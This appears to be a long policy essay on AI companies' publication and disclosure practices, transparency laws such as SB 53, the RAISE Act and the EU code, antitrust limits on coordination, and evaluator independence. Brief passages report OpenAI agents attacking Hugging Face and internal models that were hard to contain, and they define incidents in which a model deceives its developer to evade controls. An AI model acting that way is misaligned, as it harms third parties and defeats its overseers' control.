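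OpenAI also has to decide what to do with the research its models produce. In October 2026 it released about 700 AI-generated mathematics papers at once. The papers are strategic information for rival AI companies because they show how good OpenAI's models are at mathematics, though not how to train one. According to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026), Hugo Duminil-Copin criticised the release and warned that it could discourage young scholars. A publication policy that considers only racing and misuse would have missed this problem, since the people who complained were not rivals and nobody had misused anything. A slower release arranged with mathematicians might have reduced the problem.

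### Anthropic

Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published work on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress, as Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues note in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that a prominent member of staff said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although some of this research still stayed internal. A second researcher later said that teams "do some calculus", comparing how useful a paper would be with the effort of writing it. On this account, much of the weighing falls to the people who did the research, who know it best but may know less about what rivals could do with it.

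This policy is the closest any of these companies has come to following Bostrom's advice on safety techniques. It is limited, however, because Anthropic also sells its models, and a successful Claude model can spur competitors on even without a paper, much as o1 did.

When Anthropic was young, it sacrificed scientific credit by withholding research to avoid speeding up the field. By 2026 it was one of the market leaders, and the same policy also protected its revenue. Outsiders can't tell from the absence of papers which reason matters more.

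Anthropic has become more open with strategic information, including the risk estimates and the loss curve described above. The curve shows how quickly its capabilities research is advancing without explaining the methods, but in 2023 the company might have considered even that too much to publish.

### Google DeepMind

DeepMind used to publish research that competitors could apply directly. In 2022 its Chinchilla paper showed that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat a model four times its size trained with about the same computing power. Wasil and colleagues think the paper may have increased the number of organisations able to develop powerful language models. They also cite a *Time* interview in which Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, suggested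 that the industry's culture of open publication might have to end because the technology was becoming dangerous.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The reported reason was again mostly commercial. Researchers had to persuade several members of staff before they could publish. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. The article, published in August 2026, does not indicate that the company has since relaxed the rules.

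Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This is more worrying than the embargo, because the scientific record is still complete after a six-month delay, whereas withholding unflattering results makes it misleading. Suppose a company runs ten comparisons and its model wins five. If it publishes all five wins and only one of the losses, readers will think the model wins 83% of the time.

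Outside pressure sometimes changes a decision. In May 2024, DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, but did not release the code. Many scientists protested that they could not check or build on the work, and in November the company released the code and let academics apply for the weights. But the biologists who wanted AlphaFold 3 weren't competing with Google's main business, so a protest about Gemini would probably achieve less.

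### Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba

Meta was the leading American advocate of open weights until 2025. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a public letter in July 2024 that because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, releasing them cost it less than it would cost a company such as OpenAI. Meta's position resembled that of Bostrom's mining company, which could afford to share a technique because it profited from its own deposits. The argument holds only while the company has something else to sell. Meta's decision to withhold the weights of Muse Wonder in October 2026 suggests that a company that releases weights for business reasons will probably stop when those reasons no longer apply.

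DeepSeek still publishes both weights and methods. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company lost little by publishing and earned respect for it, and that talented engineers enjoyed seeing others follow their work. He also thought that keeping a disruptive technology closed gave only a temporary advantage. Alibaba has a commercial reason to release models, since it sells the cloud computing that many customers use to run them. In 2025 it published the weights of most of its Qwen3 models but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service.

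Both Chinese companies are much less open about strategic information than about technical information. In the 2025 transparency index described earlier, both scored lower than Anthropic, which publishes no weights for its models. Neither takes part in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of warnings. A reader of DeepSeek's papers can learn how to train a reasoning model, but not how DeepSeek uses its unreleased models or what it would do if one seemed dangerous. The leading American companies do almost the reverse. The Chinese policy poses the greater risk of misuse, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. A government trying to judge how close the race is would learn more from the American policy.

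### Motives besides safety

Companies keep methods as trade secrets partly because publishing them earns so little. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas told the science journalist 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, that AI companies often gain little by disclosing a technical advance, whereas in the drug industry a patent protects a discovery after the company publishes it. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gave the example of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which Google published in 2017. Google patented parts of it, but nobody pays Google for using it.

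Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, which supports openness, argues that most of the drawbacks of transparency have so far concerned competition between companies, assuming OpenAI and Anthropic will not release their best weights. If so, safety is a poor justification for much of what companies withhold. But the argument applies better to descriptions of data and testing than to a training method that would bring several more developers to the frontier.

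Secrecy also slows the companies that practise it, since each loses access to the others' work. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes how private research has slowed the exchange of ideas that once made AI a busy field. People who want AI to advance more slowly may see this as a benefit.

**Recruitment.** For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT's release, some leading companies told employees to keep achievements secret or stop publishing papers, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. If researchers care enough about publishing, a company that restricts it can expect to lose staff.

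DeepMind's hiring is a possible test of whether restricting publication makes it harder to attract and keep staff. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that uses public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten AI companies. DeepMind made 49% of the ten companies' research and engineering hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26. It hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have weakened one of the company's main attractions.

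It is doubtful that limits on publishing were the main reason people left DeepMind, because 60% of those who left over the past year went to companies that also guard their best methods (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). Anthropic hired 22 people for each departure in 2025, despite its presumption against publishing capabilities research. Current and former DeepMind staff also mentioned cash offers, low morale and shares in companies about to go public. Publishing probably matters most to researchers who want to do open-ended science, some of whom left to start their own companies. For the rest, money and the chance to work at a leading AI company seem to make up for not being able to publish.

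**Reputation.** A company may prefer to publish only research that makes it look careful. OpenAI has reportedly been reluctant to publish a problem without a solution, which would have this effect whether or not it was intended. Such a rule is particularly bad for safety, because outsiders could help most with unsolved problems. Disclosure can also improve a company's reputation, as the praise for OpenAI's figures shows.

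In September 2026 the investor Michael Burry accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using fears about AI to build hype before possible share listings, according to IBTimes UK's *'Most Published Science Is Fake,' Says Michael Burry* (2026). Warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. A wish to attract investors could explain why a company publishes alarming benchmark scores, but it explains less well why OpenAI disclosed that its pretraining had been nearly stuck for years. Burry's accusation is a good reason to check the companies' figures, but it does not show that the figures are wrong, since a true claim can also be profitable.

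The first developer to publish a measurement may persuade everyone else to adopt it as a standard. OpenAI released its pretraining losses partly to promote loss as a basis for shared limits, and within two days Cotra and Denain had used the figures to estimate how much progress had accelerated. Whoever chooses the measure can affect which kinds of progress a limit restrains, so Anthropic's doubts about relying on loss are useful even though it competes with OpenAI.

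### A study of 317 AI companies

Burry supported his complaint with a well-known essay by John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research is done. Ioannidis and his colleagues had just posted a preprint, in July 2026, on AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. They searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from all 317 AI unicorns that had existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if its first or corresponding author was from the company, which usually means the company led the work or contributed a great deal to it.

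许 reports the main results:

- More than half of the companies had never led a paper.
- Together the companies had led 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 had passed peer review and 688 were preprints.
- The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received almost 40%.
- Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.
- In 2025 the companies produced about one in a thousand of all AI papers.

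The average is 6.6 papers per company, but the typical company has none. Ioannidis found this paradoxical in an industry that says it is transforming science, and asked how anyone could tell whether its claims were true and reproducible without publications. He had raised the same concern in 2015 about Theranos, a blood-testing company that turned out to be fraudulent. An earlier Stanford study of 47 healthcare unicorns gave similar results, according to Healthcare Dive. Ten of the 18 companies that were still unicorns had no highly cited medical papers, and neither did 12 of the 29 former unicorns. Those figures count only highly cited papers, so they are not directly comparable with the newer ones.

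The most important objection to the new study is that it leaves out blog posts and technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face said that peer review can take months or years, so many AI companies announce models on their own websites and release code or data there. He thinks where a company publishes matters much less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to verify the work and build on it.

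This objection is particularly strong for frontier developers. OpenAI's figures on research automation and Anthropic's system cards are among the most informative documents in the field, but neither would count as a journal article. The sample also leaves out Google and Meta because they are publicly traded, and it includes companies that may use AI without doing publishable research. The count of OpenAI's authors is similarly weak because many of the company's 4,500 employees are not researchers.

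The study is therefore good evidence that most highly valued AI start-ups contribute little to the scientific literature, but weak evidence about how much the frontier developers disclose. Ghosh's test is still strict. A company that publishes a benchmark score in a blog post without code fails it, as does a company that publishes no paper. Even a company that fully meets the test could do another kind of harm. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out that AI research may speed up the development of models with serious social and safety problems whether or not companies publish it.

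### Review before publication

A company could make these decisions more consistent by requiring a review before publication. The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, made six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in 2021, two for each of three groups:

- **Researchers** should report more about their work in papers and make it normal to discuss the harm it might lead to.
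- **Research leaders** should consider possible harm earlier in a project and praise staff who point it out.
- **Conferences and journals** should ask reviewers to look at how authors have dealt with possible harm, and set up a separate process for papers that seem risky.

A case from biology shows why early review matters. By 2011, two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that could help someone make a dangerous virus, but by then the experiments were over and other scientists had already seen the results. The board changed its mind after the teams revised their papers, and the journals published both in 2012. Reviewers could have considered whether and how to do the experiments if they had been consulted beforehand, but the board could only argue about what to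 publish.

The recommendations for conferences are less useful for frontier developers, because a company that publishes on its own website can avoid outside reviewers altogether. Wasil and colleagues therefore concentrated on procedures inside the company. They studied biology, computer security and nuclear technology, where researchers have spent much longer than in AI dealing with knowledge that can do both good and harm. Wasil and colleagues proposed three changes:

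- A Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with members from the safety and security teams, would examine sensitive work.
- Staff would fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before the company published a finding or shared a model.
- The company would store sensitive findings in a private repository with a time stamp, and could give access to people with a good reason to see them.

Researchers often object to secrecy because they will lose the credit if someone else publishes first. The repository addresses this with a time stamp, which lets them prove later when they had the result. It would also help a company share a finding with safety researchers without making it public. But it would put the company's most dangerous ideas in one place, making it an attractive target for spies.

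The board would be better able than the authors to notice danger, because its members would see findings from several projects and have less to gain from any one paper. But since they would still work for the company, they could resist a researcher who is too eager to publish more easily than a chief executive who wants to hide an embarrassing result. Adding an outside member, as Navaie suggests for his committee, would help the board resist that pressure from above. Requiring written reasons for refusals as well as approvals would also help, since a board that has to justify only approvals will find it easier to refuse.

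A slow review can also be harmful. Lack of time probably explains much of the safety research that laboratories leave unpublished, and a questionnaire adds to the work. *On closed-door AI safety research* recommends channels for quick, uncertain results, such as short research notes on a company blog. A company could combine these channels with a review by asking a few screening questions about every result and sending only the worrying results to the board.

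### The unilateralist's curse

A good review inside one company does not solve the problem if several companies have the same result. If any of them can publish it, the company most optimistic about the consequences in practice decides for all of them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. Honest mistakes are enough to cause it, even if no one is reckless.

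Suppose five laboratories find the same result independently. Publishing it would do one unit of net harm, but none of them knows this. Each estimates the net benefit as the true value, −1, plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single laboratory makes this mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five does is

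1 − 0.84^5 = 0.58

A harmful result that a single laboratory would probably withhold is more likely than not to be published when several laboratories have it. With ten laboratories, the chance is 82%.

The next table compares different ways of deciding. Its last column assumes that publication would do one unit of good instead.

| Who decides | Chance of publishing the harmful result | Chance of publishing the beneficial result |
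|---|---|---|
| One laboratory alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | Almost 100% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five together | 0.01% | 42% |

Majority voting does well at both preventing harmful publications and allowing beneficial ones. Requiring unanimity is safe, but it lets the most pessimistic laboratory decide and so blocks more than half of the beneficial results.

However, the laboratories can't vote on a result without telling one another about it, and a laboratory that believes only it has the result would be giving away a secret. A laboratory that has to decide alone can instead set a higher standard for publishing. In this example, if each of the five published only when its estimate was above about 0.83, the chance that any of them would publish the harmful result would fall back to 16%. A laboratory can also treat its competitors' silence as evidence. If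 several of them probably have the same result and none has published it, they may have seen a danger that it missed, though they may also just be protecting their profits.

The example exaggerates the problem because it assumes that the laboratories make independent mistakes. They hire from one another and read the same papers, so they are likely to misjudge a result in the same direction. If their errors were identical, five laboratories would be no more likely to publish than one, but a vote among them would not improve the decision.

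Wasil and colleagues apply the idea to careless developers as well as mistaken ones. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build AGI were very careful, the least careful 10% might be the most likely to scale up and deploy a powerful model. They conclude that publishing to everyone disproportionately benefits incautious developers. Other careful groups may still need sensitive results, which is a reason to share them with selected recipients rather than with nobody.

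### What researchers think

In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the largest version of GPT-2, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey. They report in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that 59% supported review before publication for work with "some chance of adverse impact". Most also favoured sharing every aspect of research openly. The two views are compatible if researchers see review as an exception for risky work.

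Their support for openness depended heavily on what was being shared. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Krakovna had made a similar distinction three years earlier, between papers and runnable code.

Only 17% of those contacted took part, and people interested in governance may have been more willing to answer. The question also did not specify who would review the papers. A researcher might welcome comments from colleagues but object to a veto by the company's lawyers, and DeepMind's procedure seems closer to the veto.

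Zhang and colleagues ran their survey in 2019, before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what researchers want today. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and found that 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority, almost the same as the 68% in 2019. But the 2023 survey was mainly about forecasts and risks. Opinion on publication may have changed more, because many of the 2019 respondents have probably since had to choose between a university where they could publish and a company where they could not.

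## What outsiders can require, learn and check

Most of the disclosures described so far were voluntary, so a company could stop making them when they became inconvenient. The EU has required some of them since August 2025, and California since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed one too.

### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts what California should do instead. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and the state would collect evidence to check them.

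California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) followed that September. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which have trained a model above the state's compute threshold and have revenues of more than $500 million a year. The act concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident involving a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A large developer must publish two documents:

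- **A frontier AI framework** describes how the company tests for catastrophic risks and reduces them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the models it uses internally.
- **A transparency report** accompanies each new frontier model. It gives the model's intended uses, summarises the risk assessments and their results, and states how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

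A company must follow its own framework or risk a penalty. But the act sets no minimum standard for the commitments in that framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to keep them vague.

Other information goes only to officials. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request, though from January 2027 the office will produce an annual summary without company names.

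The act lets a company redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, but the act does not require it to show that version to anyone.

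### New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's, and she signed the final version in March 2026. The state's Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential reports and can write further regulations.

The EU's AI Act covers more technical information. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, such as the one Anthropic issued for Claude Opus 5. The provider must also document the model's architecture, size, training method and compute, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter applies to the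 most capable models. The Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the American threshold.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI give the AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish only summaries, and only where these help people assess or reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, though companies that don't sign still have to obey the AI Act.

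| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Framework, report on each new model | Framework, report on each new model | Summary of training content; where needed, summaries of the framework and model report |
| Sent to officials | Internal-use risk summaries, incident reports | The same, plus a statement of ownership | Full framework and model report, incident reports; technical documentation on request |
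| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Allowed redactions | Trade secrets, security, public safety, legal duties | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

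### Whether the duties concern strategic information

Nearly all the information the two states make developers publish is strategic, such as risk thresholds, test results and governance procedures. Neither state asks for architecture, code or weights. Registering in New York confirms that a company has used more than 10^26 operations on a model, but that is only a lower bound, and rivals would already assume the leading companies have exceeded it.

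The exceptions concern safety techniques and training data. A company's framework must describe its safeguards and cybersecurity practices, but need not give enough detail for others to copy them. A separate California law requires developers to post documentation about their training data, as the EU does. The EU also requires developers to disclose much more technical information, but the most useful parts go to officials who must keep them confidential.

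Lawmakers have therefore drawn roughly the same line as Krakovna. But the states also treat strategic information about released models differently from strategic information about internal ones, which is harder to defend. The public learns about a model's risks when the company releases it, while summaries of the risks from internal use go only to officials. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments of those internal risks public, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

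Legislators justified the secrecy by saying that disclosing these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched vulnerability, but a weaker one to withhold a company's overall estimate of risk, which Anthropic already publishes voluntarily.

### Enforcement in December 2026

A company required to publish a safety framework may not follow it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to check and has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to satisfy opponents and cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is 0.2% of a year's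 revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. One qualifies if:

- a catastrophic risk has led to actual harm;
- somebody has died or suffered injury because a model escaped control, or because of unauthorised access to its weights; or
- a model has deceived its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

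OpenAI's agents did little damage when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026, so SB 53 probably did not require a report unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in this way. Yet the attack helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. The EU code is stricter on security and requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

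Supporters see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the act, calls it a critical first step but recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and ensure officials learn enough about serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable defence of a first law if lawmakers use the evidence to improve later ones.

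*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends state standards, independent testing from training to deployment and wider incident reporting. It would also let the state order a dangerous model shut down and limit recursive self-improvement. These are still proposals, but Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

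New York has opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a special enforcement unit on 17 November. One state may not know about an incident reported to another. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

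### The federal framework

The US government learns about some models before anyone else outside the companies that develop them, but reveals little about the process. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this works like a licence in practice. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models.

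Outsiders cannot easily judge whether such decisions are sound. The Information (November 2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government was withholding details of the framework. Some details of the tests might help criminals or foreign rivals, but the criteria for delaying a release are more like the governance procedures that California requires companies to publish.

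It is also unclear who is in charge of the tests. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is supposed to be independent, but officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News. If political staff can influence the tests, a favourable result is less reassuring, and a company that has angered the White House has reason to fear an unfavourable one.

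### Competition law

A developer that wants to coordinate with its rivals must also consider competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, whatever the justification, and judge most others by their effects on competition. An agreement among leading companies to release models later or train them more slowly would be legally risky because it would restrict what customers can buy. Privately exchanging detailed plans is also risky, because a court may treat the exchange as evidence of an agreement.

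A concern for safety is not a general defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Two cases against carmakers show why regulators distrust agreements to develop technology more slowly. In 1969 the US government accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. An AI slowdown would be meant to reduce harm, but a company could claim that purpose for almost any agreement with its rivals.

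On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for an AI slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Public statements alone seem to be weak evidence of such an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint by telephone and internet subscribers because companies that behave alike may each be acting independently. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing models, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement to slow down.

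The subscribers could reply that Amodei's essay was an offer and that his rivals accepted it by responding favourably. Even if the subscribers lose, the case may discourage executives from discussing their intentions, which would make coordination harder.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

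Cybersecurity offers a precedent for both. In 2014 the US competition authorities said in guidance that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. Congress added an exemption the following year.

Similar guidance could protect companies that share jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, but it would give much less protection to an agreement on pace, because release dates and training schedules are business plans. The safest legal route to a slowdown is probably for a government to set the limit, because companies that obey a public rule do not need to agree on anything among themselves. California's recommendations would allow this for recursive self-improvement.

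### How selective disclosure misleads

Companies can comply with every disclosure law and still give a false impression. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of industries such as tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to identify four practices that can hide risks. The table pairs each practice with a well-known case from one of those industries and a way it could happen in AI.

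| Practice | Older case | How it could happen in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing what research people do | From 1954, US tobacco companies funded a research body that spent much of its money on questions other than whether smoking caused disease | A company does not test for a danger it would have to report |
| Controlling who sees the results | DuPont agreed in 2005 to pay $16.5 million after US regulators accused it of withholding information about the risks of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon | A company publishes its best comparisons and keeps the others |
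| Shaping how people interpret evidence | When patients on Merck's painkiller Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on naproxen, Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart | A company dismisses alarming behaviour as an artefact of the test |
| Avoiding acknowledgement of a risk | In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress they believed nicotine was not addictive | Managers discourage staff from putting concerns in writing |

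Drug trials also show how much selective publication can distort the evidence. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records of all 74 registered trials. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor reading the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% positive.

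Turner and colleagues could detect this only because a regulator had the complete list. AI has no equivalent, but outsiders sometimes find part of the record. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will be about two standard deviations above their true level. A reader who sees only that score cannot correct for the other 26.

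Silence can be informative if readers know a company has something to reveal. Suppose every company takes a safety test, and scores from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If readers assume a silent company has the average score of 0.5, every company above 0.5 will publish. Readers then realise that silent companies average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too. This continues until only the worst company has no reason to publish.

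The argument fails if readers don't know who took the test, as Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. If a share q of companies took it, the score s below which a company does better to stay silent satisfies

s = ((1 − q)/2 + qs²/2) / (1 − q + qs)

The right-hand side is the average score readers expect from a silent company, which may have done badly or may never have taken the test. If half the companies took it, s is about 0.41, and a company with a lower score can hide among those with no result. If 90% took it, s falls to about 0.24. Readers therefore learn more if a rule requires every company to take the same test, even if publication stays voluntary. SB 53 achieves some of this, because readers can compare the assessments a company promises in its framework with those in its transparency report, but each company still chooses what to promise.

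### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies' disclosures against a common list. The 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, uses 100 indicators covering how a company builds its model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. Wan and colleagues invited companies to report on their own disclosures and gathered public information about those that did not.

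The leading frontier developers scored far below IBM's 95. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Meta had scored 60 the year before. The new indicators may explain part of its decline, but the decline is also consistent with the company's retreat from open publication.

A common list of questions makes omissions easy to see, because a company cannot leave out the ones it dislikes. The total score is less useful because every indicator counts equally. A company can lose as many points for withholding a training method that would help its rivals as another earns for describing the data behind a harmless model. The index also measures only whether a company has disclosed something, so someone with access to the company's systems must check whether the disclosure is true.

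### Who controls an evaluator's report

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

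Reuters' sources said the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The fear is reasonable, because someone with an employee's access could learn technical information worth far more than a test score. But another source, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that what they regard as intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this had led to arguments and redactions.

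*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, a summary by Stan (2026), reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It said it kept the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

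OpenAI's rule is better in principle, since readers at least learn that something is missing. Anthropic's exception is hard to justify as a safeguard against mistakes, because the company could correct errors without a veto. A new evaluator has less reputation to lose and may need the company's approval to get more work.

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations had already set out stricter terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They wanted evaluators to:

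- have full editorial control;
- have no significant other business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings;
- disclose their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms of the work.

They also wanted each company to use several evaluation organisations and let them report disagreements, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from choosing a lenient one.

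Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator shows how hard these conditions are to meet. In September it named Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help large companies use Claude. This looks like the kind of commercial relationship the signatories wanted to exclude, even if Faculty's staff are honest.

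Trade secrets need some protection, so the company could propose redactions to the evaluator's report, and an independent expert bound by confidentiality could decide on any that the evaluator disputes. The evaluator could give the government the full report in the meantime. The expert's review would delay publication a little, but it would stop a company from using a trade secret as an excuse to remove an embarrassing finding.

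### Unreleased models and the people who work on them

The public still depends on insiders for some of the most important facts. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release the strongest ones safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

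"Many" is imprecise, and employees who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. But the companies' replies do not read like denials. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

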